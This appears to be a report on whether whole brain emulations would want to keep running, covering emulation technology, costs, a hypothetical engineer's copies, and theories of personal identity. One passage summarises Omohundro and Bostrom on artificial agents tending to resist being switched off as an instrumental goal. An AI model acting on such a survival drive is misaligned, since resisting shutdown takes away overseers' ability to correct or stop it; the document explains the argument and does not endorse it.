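# Why emulated people would want to keep running, and how they might secure it

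## Emulated people and the difference between running, slowing, pausing and deleting them

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one, but people have argued about the idea for more than thirty years because a person who existed as a running program would differ from everyone alive today in basic ways. Someone could run the program fast or slowly, copy it, stop it, store it and start it again. It would be active only while somebody paid for the computer, which raises the questions of how much an emulated person would care about staying active and how they could ensure it.

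### From a brain to a program

The economist Robin Hanson (1994) described in *If Uploads Come First* how a brain could be emulated. Scientists first identify small units of the brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) that have few internal states and few ways of affecting one another, and work out a rule for how each kind of unit changes in response to its neighbours. Then they take one real brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections. A computer models each unit, connects the models in the same pattern, and applies the rules repeatedly. If the rules are good enough, the emulation responds to inputs much as the original brain did.

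Hanson compares emulating a brain to porting a program to a new machine. A programmer can do that without understanding the program, provided she understands the language it is written in. Similarly, someone could copy a brain that has a sense of humour without knowing how the brain produces it. The emulation would also need a robotic or simulated body, because Hanson thought that a mind with no connection to the world would probably go mad.

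Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation does so by having the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably produce a false one, where an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. This matters for any question about what emulated people would want, because an emulation's plea to keep running would come from whatever makes the original person want to live, whereas if the diary model output the same plea, that would be evidence about the diary.

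### How far the technology had come by 2026

Emulating a brain involves recording its activity while it is alive, mapping its wiring after death, and running a model built from both. Researchers have completed only some of these steps, and only in very small animals.

Wiring maps are furthest along. To make one, technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick, image the slices under an electron microscope and trace each cell through the stack. In September 2026 an international team announced a complete map of the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole, and Zanichelli and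 colleagues note that proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Recording neural activity is less advanced. As of their 2025 survey, no one had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution, even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300.

A wiring map also leaves out how strongly each connection acts. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that synapses that look alike can behave differently. They propose learning to predict a synapse's behaviour from its image, using tissue in which both have been measured, but say that the paired data this requires do not yet exist. A copy of somebody with the right wiring but the wrong connection strengths would presumably not be that person.

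Computing power looks like less of an obstacle. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 86 billion simplified neurons and 100 trillion connections on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer. But the program generated the wiring statistically, within limits set by brain scans, so the model was not a copy of any particular person. The connections also never changed, so it could not form lasting memories.

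Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 fly neurons that steers a simulated body towards food. Eon says the model largely lacks learning and hormonal change, among other things, and its head of engineering agreed that the company had not made a full copy of a fly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how the biologist Bing Wen Brunton responded by posting a preprint on a project her team had already begun. The team joined a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained the combination to walk. Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that the underlying brain model is right.

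Forecasts of when human brains could be emulated are imprecise. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, names experimental data as the main barrier and suggests that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that simulating a human brain is "likely a few decades" away. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) gives a twenty-year horizon for a "functional digital twin", which may be much less than a copy of a particular person. A Stanford project announced in November 2026 plans to train a model of the human brain on data gathered over five years, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about whether the project is feasible or useful.

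### What it costs to keep someone running

An emulation needs hardware, electricity to run it, cooling to remove the heat, and a building to house it all. These are continuing expenses, because machines wear out and power and space cost money for as long as they are used. In his book *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) estimates that emulations would spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling, and that cooling pipes would fill roughly half the volume of their cities.

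Nobody knows how much it would cost to run an emulated person. The model that Feng and colleagues built needed at least 4,608 supercomputer nodes just to fit in memory, even though it saved space by regenerating connections from random seeds instead of storing them. That method wouldn't work for a real person's wiring. At the other extreme, Hanson imagined in 1994 a body seven millimetres tall, with a brain built from molecular-scale mechanical computers, that would live about 260 times faster than a human and use 16 watts.

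The relation between cost and speed is easier to pin down than the level. Objective time is time on an ordinary clock, subjective time is time as the emulation lives it, and speed is the second divided by the first, so an ordinary human has speed 1. Hanson assumes that cost is proportional to speed, probably from at least a million times slower than a human to a million times faster:

cost per unit of objective time = *c* × *s*

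Here *s* is the speed and *c* is the cost of running the emulation at speed 1 for one unit of objective time. The reasoning is that running twice as fast takes twice as many calculations per second, and so about twice as much hardware.

Suppose an emulation has a sum *B* to spend, and each subjective day costs *c* to run. If it runs at speed *s* for an objective time *t*, it lives through *s* × *t* of subjective time and pays *c* × *s* × *t*. When the money runs out, *B* = *c* × *s* × *t*, so it has had *B*/*c* of subjective time, whatever its speed. For example, if *c* is $100 (an invented figure) and *B* is $36,500, the emulation can buy 365 subjective days. It can spread them over one year at speed 1, a little under nine hours at speed 1,000, or a thousand years at speed 1/1,000. This holds only if the money earns no interest and *c* stays the same. With interest, running more slowly buys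 more subjective time.

There is a little evidence that cost is proportional to speed. When Feng and colleagues gave their whole-brain model four times as many nodes, it ran about 3.8 times as fast. With a half-brain model, efficiency fell to 71 per cent on the largest machine, because the processors could no longer fully overlap communication with computation. These tests cover only a factor of four to eight on present hardware, while Hanson's range spans a factor of a trillion, so the formula is best treated as a working assumption. It must also fail at very low speeds, since holding a brain's state in memory costs something even when the brain isn't running.

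### Five conditions

Ruth is a hypothetical bridge engineer who agreed to be scanned at fifty. Two emulated copies of her are running. They had identical memories when one split from the other a year ago, but they have since diverged. One now checks designs for a railway, and the other teaches. These two and any further copies make up Ruth's lineage. The railway copy is running short of money.

While she runs at full speed, she loses nothing, and her only problem is paying the next bill. Full speed here means fast enough to keep up with the people she deals with. Among humans that is speed 1, which costs $100 a day. In an office where everybody runs a thousand times faster, it is speed 1,000, which costs $100,000 per objective day.

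She could run slowly instead. At speed 1/1,000 the bill drops to ten cents a day, and an objective year takes just under nine hours of her time. She keeps her memories and plans, and each dollar still buys as much experienced time as before. But she can't keep up with the world. Ten seconds of speech from a colleague at speed 1 lasts a hundredth of a second for her, so she can't hold a conversation with him, and the same problem rules out most paid work. She can return to full speed whenever somebody pays the difference, but she will have missed the years in which her friends grew old or her profession changed its methods.

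To pause Ruth, the operator stops her program and archives its exact state. She then experiences nothing, and if someone restarts her in forty years she will feel no gap. As with slow running, she will have missed those years of other people's company. While paused, she also can't act for herself, so she can't earn money, object, or notice that the storage company is going bankrupt. The pause is reversible only if the file survives, suitable hardware exists, and somebody with the authority to restart her wants to. If nobody ever restarts her, her experience is the same as if the operator had deleted her on the first day of the pause.

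If the hardware fails and the newest archive copy is a month old, the Ruth who wakes up lacks that month. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a copy at least every five subjective minutes. If they did, an accident would erase at most five subjective minutes of experience. Poor record-keeping blurs the line between an intended pause and the next condition.

Termination means stopping a particular copy for good. Suppose the operator ends the railway copy and keeps no record of her final state, while the teacher carries on. A year of memories and friendships is lost, along with whatever that year changed in her. The operator can make another Ruth from the teacher, or from an archive from before the split, but nobody can bring back this one. Whether Ruth has died or has only forgotten a year depends on one's theory of personal identity. The length of a copy's separate life also varies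 widely. Hanson uses "spur" for a copy made to do a short task and then ended or slowed down, and a spur might have lived separately for only an hour.

Finally, the operator may erase every remaining copy of Ruth, including the teacher and all archives. Then nobody is left who remembers being Ruth or can take up her projects, and no saved state exists from which to restart her. Only a second scan of the original brain could bring her back, and Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brains they record.

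### The claim and its two early authors

This report examines the claim that an emulated person would strongly prefer running on bearable terms to having its current copy terminated, even if other copies of the same person kept running. "Strongly" means that it would give up a good deal of income, leisure or speed to avoid termination. It might accept running slowly or being paused as second best. The claim is a prediction about preferences. Whether ending a copy would be wrong, or whether anyone owes it runtime, is a separate moral question, since people can badly want things they have no right to.

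The claim also assumes that emulations have experiences and interests, which is disputed. Hanson conceded in 1994 that some people would doubt whether an upload felt anything, and replied that it would have to act as if it did. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their survey. The rest of the argument grants the assumption. Much of the prediction would hold without it, because software that behaves exactly like a frightened person will still try to avoid deletion, but deletion would not be bad for software that had no experiences or interests.

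Among early works, Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) comes closest to claiming that emulated people would want to keep running. Shulman considers a business that copies a well-rested worker, has the copy do a short job, deletes it and starts again with a fresh one. "Self-concerned individuals", he writes, "would prefer to escape". By self-concerned he means emulations that care whether their current copy survives, and not only whether their lineage does. Hanson expects most emulations to mind deletion much less. In *If Uploads Come First* he predicted that evolution would favour those who regard the end of a recent copy as a small loss of memory, and in *The Age of Em* he describes emulations as seeing the end of a short-lived copy as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember.

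Hanson's and Shulman's views are closer than those lines suggest. Hanson acknowledged in 1994 that many people would refuse to make risky copies because they would so dislike the prospect of such a "death". Shulman expects an unregulated market to favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations ready to sacrifice individual copies for shared aims. His remark about escape applies only to self-concerned emulations, and for them it is close to true by definition. It remains unclear how many emulations would be self-concerned, and whether they would stay so once it kept them from earning a living.

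## Why an emulated person would want to keep running

Four arguments support the prediction that an emulated person would want to keep running. It would have inherited the human aversion to dying. It would have projects that need somebody running to pursue them. Being ended would deprive it of whatever good its future held. And emulated people who want to go on would leave more copies than those who don't. Each argument could be wrong without undermining the others, and they give reasons to avoid different things. For instance, an emulation that cared only about its projects might dread a badly timed pause but hardly mind termination.

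### The inherited aversion to dying

Ruth, like most people, strongly wants to stay alive. A faithful emulation of her reproduces the causes of her behaviour, including whatever causes that desire, so the emulated Ruth should try to avoid anything she regards as her own death. The conclusion that she would try to avoid termination also assumes that she would regard the end of her current copy as her own death, which is the easiest premise to doubt.

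Human fear of death evolved in bodies and responds to falling, choking and bleeding, none of which happens in deletion. An operator could stop Ruth between one thought and the next. Her ancestors also never faced a death after which someone with their memories carried on. Hanson compares losing a recent copy to forgetting a party, and in a later online debate he said that terror at an approaching end depends far more on framing and psychology than on how much "death" there is.

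But people also dread deaths they know about and can't feel coming. A patient who feels well will go through months of chemotherapy because of a shadow on a scan, and an emulation who reads that her account runs out on Friday is in a similar position. So the lack of bodily alarm doesn't seriously weaken the argument. It is harder to say whether Ruth would count losing one of two copies as a death, and nobody can observe the answer yet. That doubt doesn't arise if hers is the last copy, because no other copy would carry on.

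The argument also depends on how good the emulation is and whom it copies. Hanson expected most early models that weren't quite good enough to go mad or attempt suicide, because they would get details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong. In June 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan, criticising *The Age of Em* on Econlib, pointed out that Hanson argues by analogy from how humans typically behave, while also saying that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample. Caplan expects them to pick humble workaholics with little personal life. Such people may want to live as much as anyone, but we couldn't learn that from surveys of ordinary attitudes to death.

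Ruth's inherited aversion to death therefore applies most clearly to erasing her last copy. It applies to ending one copy among several only if she sees that as dying. A pause is more like general anaesthesia, which people accept when they trust the hospital to wake them. Being run slowly isn't death on any view, although an inherited liking for company would make Ruth dislike it.

### Projects that need somebody running

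Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself unless its designers counteract the tendency. His example was a robot built to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist that even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims, including survival, help with so many final aims that many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

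Both were writing about artificial agents, but the reasoning applies to any agent that plans, including an emulated engineer such as Ruth. Ruth wants something to happen. It is more likely to happen if someone keeps working on it, and she is the best person available to do so. So she has a reason to keep running, even if she doesn't fear death.

The weak point is whether she really is the best available person. Bostrom himself noted that software agents can make exact duplicates of themselves, and that keeping one particular instance going therefore need not matter much to them. Suppose the railway copy cares only about a certain bridge opening safely. She puts the chance at 90 per cent if she stays on the job, 85 per cent if the teaching copy replaces her, and 40 per cent if no copy of Ruth is left. (The figures are invented.) If *V* is the value she places on a safe opening, then

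value of her own continued running = *V* × (0.90 − 0.85) = 0.05 × *V*

while the value of keeping at least one Ruth running is *V* × (0.85 − 0.40), or nine times as much. On these numbers she should give up a good deal to save her lineage and rather little to save herself. If the $100 a day that keeps her running would do more for the bridge by paying for somebody else, the same reasoning tells her to stop.

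How easily one copy can replace another depends on what they have learned since they split. A reader of Caplan's article on Econlib suggested switching on an emulated chef, asking for a recipe and switching the chef off again. Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. So a copy that has spent a year on the railway is much harder to replace than a spur that split off an hour ago. Some aims are also harder to hand over to another copy because they refer to the person who has them. Ruth may want to walk across the bridge herself, or to be there when her sister's children grow up. Those aims give her a strong reason to keep this copy going, but only because she already cares about her own future for its own sake, so here the instrumental argument depends on one of the others.

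Deadlines matter if she wants to keep running to finish a project, but not if her motive is inherited aversion. If the operator pauses both Ruths until after the bridge opens, the project loses as much as if he had deleted them. Running at 1/1,000 speed is nearly as bad, because she would get less than nine hours of work done in a year. If the project can wait, such as a proof or a history of a dead language, she loses little by being paused or run slowly.

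### The good that ending takes away

Epicurus argued around 300 BC that death is nothing to us, because everything good or bad for a person lies in what they feel, and the dead feel nothing. He added that death is never present while we exist. His argument fits terminating an emulation even better than it fits human death, which often hurts. An unannounced deletion would involve no pain, decline or fear.

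Thomas Nagel's essay *Death* (1970) gives the best-known modern answer. Nagel held that something can be bad for a person because of the good it deprives them of, even if they never feel the loss. He asks us to imagine an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind, but we still think something terrible has happened to him, because we compare his condition with the life he would otherwise have had. Some object that a dead person is no longer around to suffer the misfortune. Nagel replied that the victim is the person who used to exist, and that a misfortune need not happen at a particular moment in the victim's experience.

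The argument is that Ruth's future would be good on balance, and that termination would be bad for her because it would deprive her of that future. To predict from this that she would want to keep running, we must also assume that people generally want to avoid what they can see is bad for them. This is often true, though there are exceptions, such as smoking.

An emulation might lose far more by being terminated than a human does by dying. A human who dies in an accident at eighty-five loses perhaps a few years. An emulation of the same age might lose centuries, because it has no ageing body and its owner can replace worn-out hardware. That could be an overestimate, as Hanson raised the possibility that minds have a limited useful span, and that after a few hundred or thousand subjective years emulations would go mad in some unknown way or gradually lose the ability to learn. Money could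 also limit the loss, because an emulation loses only the time it could have afforded to run. If running costs $100 a subjective day, an emulation with $3,000 and no prospect of income, loans or gifts has thirty subjective days to lose, however long its software could last.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes the "vast collective benefits" that mass-produced digital minds could enjoy. A collective benefit is a total over many minds, so it doesn't show how much any one emulation has to lose. Somebody could increase the total by deleting an emulated person, Ruth, and running two happier people on her hardware. Only the part of the benefit that would have gone to Ruth gives her a reason of her own to object.

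A post by Jeff Kaufman, *Value of a Computational Process?* (2012), separates this argument from the one about projects. Kaufman imagines that doctors scan a person after a bad accident and run the emulation on a computer. The emulated person asks to be left alone, cuts off all communication, and happily explores their introverted nature. Then somebody proposes switching the emulation off and using the hardware for something else, since nobody will know the difference. Kaufman thinks this would be wrong, and concludes that the process has value apart from any effect on the world.

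That is a moral judgement, but the example is useful for the prediction too. The recluse does no work that affects anybody else and has no visitors to disappoint, but would presumably still object if told of the plan, because the days ahead would have been good. Kaufman also asks whether one might run somebody's happiest few moments repeatedly, or find patterns simpler than a human mind that yield more value per dollar. If value per dollar is what matters morally, the person who wants the hardware may have a case. But the recluse's reason for wanting to continue doesn't depend on whether running the recluse is the best use of the machine.

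By the deprivation argument, a pause does no harm in itself. Nagel remarked that if people could freeze themselves without shortening their conscious lives, there would be no reason to pity them while they were frozen. The same applies to slow running, since Ruth's savings buy as many subjective days at slow speed as at full speed. But a pause from which nobody ever wakes her deprives her of as much as deletion would. Erasing the last copy deprives her of her whole future. Terminating one copy while another survives could be an equal loss or a rather small one, depending on whether the surviving copy's future counts as belonging to the terminated copy.

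### People who decline to go on leave fewer copies

The selection argument starts from how people come to be copied and predicts what emulations would want. In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have to earn its own living. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living at the going wage. People with a low threshold for a life worth living keep agreeing after wages have fallen and others have begun to refuse. Their copies inherit the low threshold and agree in turn.

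Small differences in willingness to be copied would have large effects. Suppose that a thousand people have had their brains scanned, and that ten of them, and all their copies, accept every offer to be copied. After ten rounds of copying, each of the ten has become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 emulations, or 10,240 in total. The 990 people who refused still have one each, so about 91 per cent of the population comes from people who said yes. Hanson concludes that most emulations would soon be people who "value life even when life is hard or short". Investors would speed this up by lending to the candidates most likely to accept hard terms and repay. But he expects that people who copy themselves just because they like having copies around would multiply for a while and then fall behind, because their copies wouldn't earn back the money spent on them.

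Selection of this kind favours people who agree to be copied and who keep working once they exist, but not necessarily people who care about their current copy. A lineage whose members willingly end themselves when a job is done could leave more copies than one whose members each insist on staying, and Hanson expects it to. If owners make the copies without asking, an emulation's enthusiasm for life also has no direct effect on how many copies there are.

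But even an owner would rather not copy somebody who is likely to give up, because the cost of starting and training the copy would be wasted. So selection should weed out people who would rather stop than work, whoever does the choosing. The people left would want to go on while there is work to do, but the claim about termination requires more than that. Chance could matter as much as selection. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost all the jobs, and in that case the attitudes of those few dozen would matter more than any general tendency.

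Selection works most strongly against emulated people who want the last copy of their lineage to be lost, because a lineage with no copies can no longer compete. It also works against those who choose long pauses or slow running when they could be earning. But it may favour those who accept the termination of one copy among many over those who resist it.

### When deletion would be better than running

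An emulation has reason to keep running only if its conditions are bearable, and it can't always choose them. Hanson warned in 1994 that thieves who stole a single copy could secretly run millions of duplicates and torture them into working. He therefore expected emulations to be somewhat paranoid. They might prefer to live in physical bodies, with "skulls" built to destroy the brain if anyone broke in or if the owner gave the command. They would hesitate to travel by sending themselves over a network without strong cryptography.

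Someone who installs such a skull would rather lose the current copy than let strangers run it. She may still care about living, because if a recent archive copy is safe at home, she loses only the experience since she last saved. The skull also protects everyone in her lineage from sharing a future with enslaved copies. But each extra archive copy she stores to guard against permanent loss makes theft more likely, because it gives a thief another target.

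*Lena*, a short story by qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about the first usable scan of a human brain. Researchers scan a graduate student called Miguel Acevedo in 2031, and for some years they make copies only with his permission. By 2049 people are sharing the file and experimenting on it without asking. He tries to stop them, but his attempts spread the file further, and American courts then rule that he has no right to control its use. By the time he dies in 2073, his copies have lived more than 152 billion subjective years in total, or about ten times as many counting the illicit and modified ones. The story is fiction and can't show how likely any of this is, but it does show why control over one's own brain would not be enough to protect one's copies. Acevedo's death changes nothing for his copies, and a person who wanted to prevent their future would have had to destroy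 the file before anyone else had it.

How a person weighs such a future depends partly on how she counts her copies. Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a universe with many versions of each person in *For The People Who Are Still Alive*. He says that he doesn't care about having more future selves but wants the largest possible proportion of them to be happy. By that standard, one theft could outweigh everything else. If one Ruth lives well and a thief runs 999 miserable copies, only one in a thousand of her future selves is happy. Someone who cared only about the copy she is now would have much less reason to delete a stolen file.

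Some people have gone further and argued that nobody should become an emulation at all, because over a long enough life a cruel person is bound to get hold of a copy. If the chance of theft is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one theft in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a thousand, the total chance is 63 per cent over a thousand years, and it approaches certainty as *n* grows. But this depends on *p* staying constant. If better security halved the yearly risk every century, the total chance would level off at about 18 per cent, however long she lived. Running a stolen mind also costs money, and torture rarely earns any, so the most common danger is probably forced labour. An emulation therefore has good reason to spend heavily on security, and a reason to prefer deletion when capture is close, but the argument doesn't make deletion the better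 choice in ordinary circumstances.

### Whether wanting to live shows that a life is good

If selection leaves mostly people who want to live even when life is hard, their wanting to live is poor evidence that they are living well. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong raised this with Hanson in an online exchange about "unhappy life-loving uploads". Armstrong feared a world where vast numbers of people had little choice and perhaps much pain, and died in huge numbers, yet loved life because anyone who didn't had left no copies.

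Hanson replied that by this standard the typical animal and the typical human in history had lives not worth living, and that Armstrong must see himself as a rare exception. Armstrong said he would rather those lives had been better than more numerous, and that he would accept a future without himself or any copy of him to avoid the one Hanson described. Hanson prefers to judge lives from the inside. He advises people who dislike his forecast to look first at what emulations would enjoy and take pride in, and to listen to how they would criticize our era. *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes this advice.

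The two positions are closer than they sound, because a life can be worth living and still be much worse than another that was available. It is harder to say how much we can learn from an emulation's own opinion once selection has favoured those who want to go on. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all emulations have good lives. Before selection, 95 per cent of those with good lives want to go on, and so do 50 per cent of those with bad lives. If an emulation says she wants to go on, the chance that her life is good is 95/(95 + 50), or about 66 per cent. If selection raises the two figures to 99 and 98 per cent, the chance falls to just over 50 per cent, about what we would have guessed without asking her. We would learn more from emulations who had retired on their savings and whose attitudes no longer affected how many copies anyone made of them, although they too would come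 from lineages that had been through selection.

Hanson gives other reasons to think emulated lives would be decent. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 18*, he says poor emulations would work long hours but would not need to suffer pain, hunger, cold or sickness, and could live in surroundings we would call luxurious. According to the guide's summary, Bostrom's chapter adds that employers would probably select people who like working, and that happiness may help people work hard.

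Caplan objected on Econlib that an emulation's creators could use the threat of these miseries to make it work. Employers today seldom motivate people with pain, he says, because free workers would quit. A month later, Caplan (2016) explained why he expects most emulations to be "effectively slaves". He thinks most people won't see them as human, and they won't be human under the law either. The humans who make the first copies will decide whose brains to use and can pick docile ones. The only selfish reason left not to enslave a worker is then that the owner doesn't know what he can do. An owner of human slaves who vows to execute everyone below the ninetieth percentile of output has to kill nine-tenths of them. An owner of emulations can run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and punish any later copy that does worse.

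Hanson replied that he had never ruled out slavery, only said that there was no good reason to expect it for most emulations. He argued that research on motivating workers finds threats of pain useful only for the most routine physical labour, and that the best comparison for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive, whom pain doesn't motivate. Caplan countered that this research covers people who are free to leave. He cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and quickly produced a bomb. From that one case, we can't separate the effect of fear from that of patriotism or interest in the physics.

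In a comment on Caplan's second article, a reader named Peter McCluskey pointed out a practical difficulty with enslaving emulations. If they ran fast, a human owner who checked on them once a day would see them about once every three or four years of their time. That is like supervising sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, and slavery has not usually worked well under such conditions. The owner could appoint emulated managers who run at the workers' speed, but McCluskey expects them to sympathise with the workers, as human managers do.

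Caplan calls his scenario a great outcome because he doubts emulations would be conscious and so doesn't think anyone would suffer. Anyone who thinks they would be conscious should find it alarming. The scenario also relies on the preference that the four arguments try to establish, since a life-or-death incentive works only on a copy that minds being terminated. If the copies saw termination as no worse than forgetting a party, the owner would have to motivate them with pain instead. That would give them a reason to prefer termination to working for him, so he would have to make sure they couldn't delete themselves.

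## Whether ending one copy is death when other copies remain

If an operator ends one of Ruth's copies while another keeps running, whether Ruth dies or only loses some memories depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers call the question of personal identity. Humans can mostly ignore this question because each of us has one body and one stream of memories, which end together, but emulated people could not ignore it. Hanson expected uploads who had copied themselves many times to need richer concepts of identity, if only to decide which copies should get Christmas cards and which to punish for a crime one of them had committed.

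The theories are easiest to compare on a single case. An operator copies Ruth, an emulated engineer with fifty years of memories. The copy goes to work elsewhere, running at the same speed as the original. Later the operator terminates the copy and keeps no record of her final state, while the original carries on. In one version the copy lives for an hour and checks a drawing. In another she lives for a month, works on a building site and makes a friend there. In the last she lives for ten years, gives up engineering, learns Portuguese and marries.

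### The same body or the same process

Many people think a person is a particular physical thing, such as a living body or a brain. For an emulation, the nearest equivalent is either the hardware or the particular run of the program. Either way, this view implies that a copy is a different individual from the original as soon as she starts running, just as two cars of the same model are two cars. If the operator ends her after an hour, a person has died who existed for only an hour, though she wrongly believed she had lived for fifty years. Ending her after a month or ten years would also be a death.

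This view has odd results for software. If Ruth is her hardware, moving her to a newer machine kills her, and if she is a particular run of the program, pausing that run might kill her too. An emulation who believed she was her hardware would expect to die if she were sent over a network.

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue against a related belief. Many people think they would survive if surgeons slowly replaced their neurons with artificial ones, but would die if somebody scanned and destroyed their brain and built an artificial one from the scan. Wiley and Koene add an intermediate procedure, in which artificial neurons replace all the natural ones at the same instant, and suppose that all three procedures produce the same object, atom for atom. Instantaneous replacement then differs from slow replacement only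 in speed, and from scanning and rebuilding mainly in where the new brain ends up. They conclude that either all three preserve the person or none does. Someone who thinks survival depends on keeping the same body could accept that none does, but would then have to say that slow replacement is fatal too, and most people who hold this view don't want to accept that.

### Psychological continuity

On the psychological view, you are the person who went to bed last night because you have that person's memories, plans and character. Thomas Reid objected in 1785 that an old man may remember being an officer, and the officer may have remembered being a boy, though the old man has forgotten his boyhood. Defenders usually reply that an overlapping chain of memories and other links is enough. By that test, Ruth survives a move to a new computer, and probably the original scan.

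Copying is a harder case, because at ten on Monday two people each have an unbroken chain back to Ruth at nine. They can't both be her in the strict sense, because then they would also be each other, and they are in different places. Some philosophers therefore add a rule that continuity preserves a person only when there is a single successor, which means that Ruth stopped existing when the operator copied her, although nobody lost a memory or felt anything. Others say that the closest successor is the real one, which presumably makes the original Ruth and the copy somebody new. Under both rules the copy is a separate person, and ending her is a death even if she has run for only an hour.

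One can avoid this by treating a person as a pattern that can exist in several places. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case there could be as many instances of a person as there are copies of a book. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, distinguishes a type (the novel) from a token (the volume on your shelf). He thinks uploading loses the token but saves the type, and that saving the type may be worth that loss. If Ruth is a type, ending one copy doesn't destroy her, so nobody dies when the hour-old copy ends. But after ten years the copy has changed so much that one might call her a different type, in which case the operator who ends her destroys its only token. It is unclear how much a copy must change to become a different type.

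### Parfit and Relation R

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we shouldn't care so much about which rule is right. He imagined surgeons moving each half of his brain into a separate body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. If only one half had survived, he would have called that survival. Wiley and Koene point out that doctors sometimes remove half a brain to treat epilepsy, and that families say the patient survived. It would be strange if the success of the other half turned survival into death. But the two people can't both be identical to Parfit, and there is no good reason to pick one. He concluded that identity isn't what matters in survival.

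Parfit thought that what matters in survival is Relation R, which consists of psychological connectedness and continuity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or trait. Continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Connectedness comes in degrees, so we can ask how much is lost when a copy ends without first settling whether anyone has died.

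A crude measure is the share of the copy's remembered life that the original lacks. If *d* is the time since the split, in years, this is

*d* / (50 + *d*)

For the copy who lives an hour, the share is about one part in 440,000. It rises to about 0.17 per cent after a month and a sixth after ten years. The measure wrongly treats all time alike. A week in which Ruth loses her faith or falls in love may change her more than a year of checking drawings. People also forget, so after ten years each Ruth will have lost some memories that the other has kept. Still, the measure gives the right order of magnitude for how much more a copy has to lose after running longer.

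A copy's divergence from the original measures only the experiences that no other copy remembers. A copy who ends also loses her future, and that loss need not grow with divergence. If she could have afforded to run for another thirty years, she loses those years whether she ends an hour or a decade after being copied. Only people who count the original's future as the copy's own can call ending her after an hour trivial.

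If copies never diverge, it is doubtful that ending one causes even the loss of a future. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines isolated emulations that live exactly the same life in identical surroundings, with the same random numbers wherever chance plays a part. He asks whether running such a life many times is worth many times as much as running it once, or only about the same. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asks whether many replicas would each have their own awareness or share one. If they shared one, ending a replica that ran in perfect step with another might deprive nobody of anything. Working copies of Ruth would diverge within seconds, because they would be looking at different drawings.

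Relation R depends on causes. On Tuesday Ruth remembers Monday because Monday left traces in her, and she keeps a promise because she made it. So R connects Ruth as she was just before nine with both of her descendants, the original and the copy. Those two are alike because they share a past, but nothing the copy sees on the building site becomes a memory of the original's, and if the copy decides on Thursday to telephone her sister, the original won't do it unless she happens to have the same idea. R therefore holds much more clearly between an ancestor and her descendants than between the descendants themselves.

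The answer therefore depends on when Ruth asks. Just before nine, she can expect two successors. If one ends within the hour, the other will still remember this morning and carry out her plans, so she keeps nearly everything that matters in survival. If the copy asks at five to ten, she has no successor who will remember the last fifty-five minutes. She could trace a chain back to nine o'clock and then forward to the original's Tuesday. But a chain that can reverse direction also connects her to the original after ten years, when one of them is a married woman in another profession, so it is a poor guide to what she stands to lose.

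Parfit imagined a man who has a healthy replica on Mars and learns that he himself will die within a few days. Parfit argued that this is about as good for the man as ordinary survival, because he and his replica still share almost everything. This reasoning is much less reassuring for the ten-year copy, because so many of the direct psychological links between her and the original have gone.

### One person in several branches

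Michael Cerullo, who works with the Brain Preservation Foundation, proposed a theory called psychological branching identity, which holds that consciousness continues wherever psychological structure continues, even in more than one place. The Ruth who existed before nine survives as both the original and the copy. The Foundation's *Brain Preservation and Personal Identity Part II* argues that neither descendant has a better claim to be the continuation of the person who split, and that this removes the paradoxes that duplication causes for theories based on the body or on a single successor.

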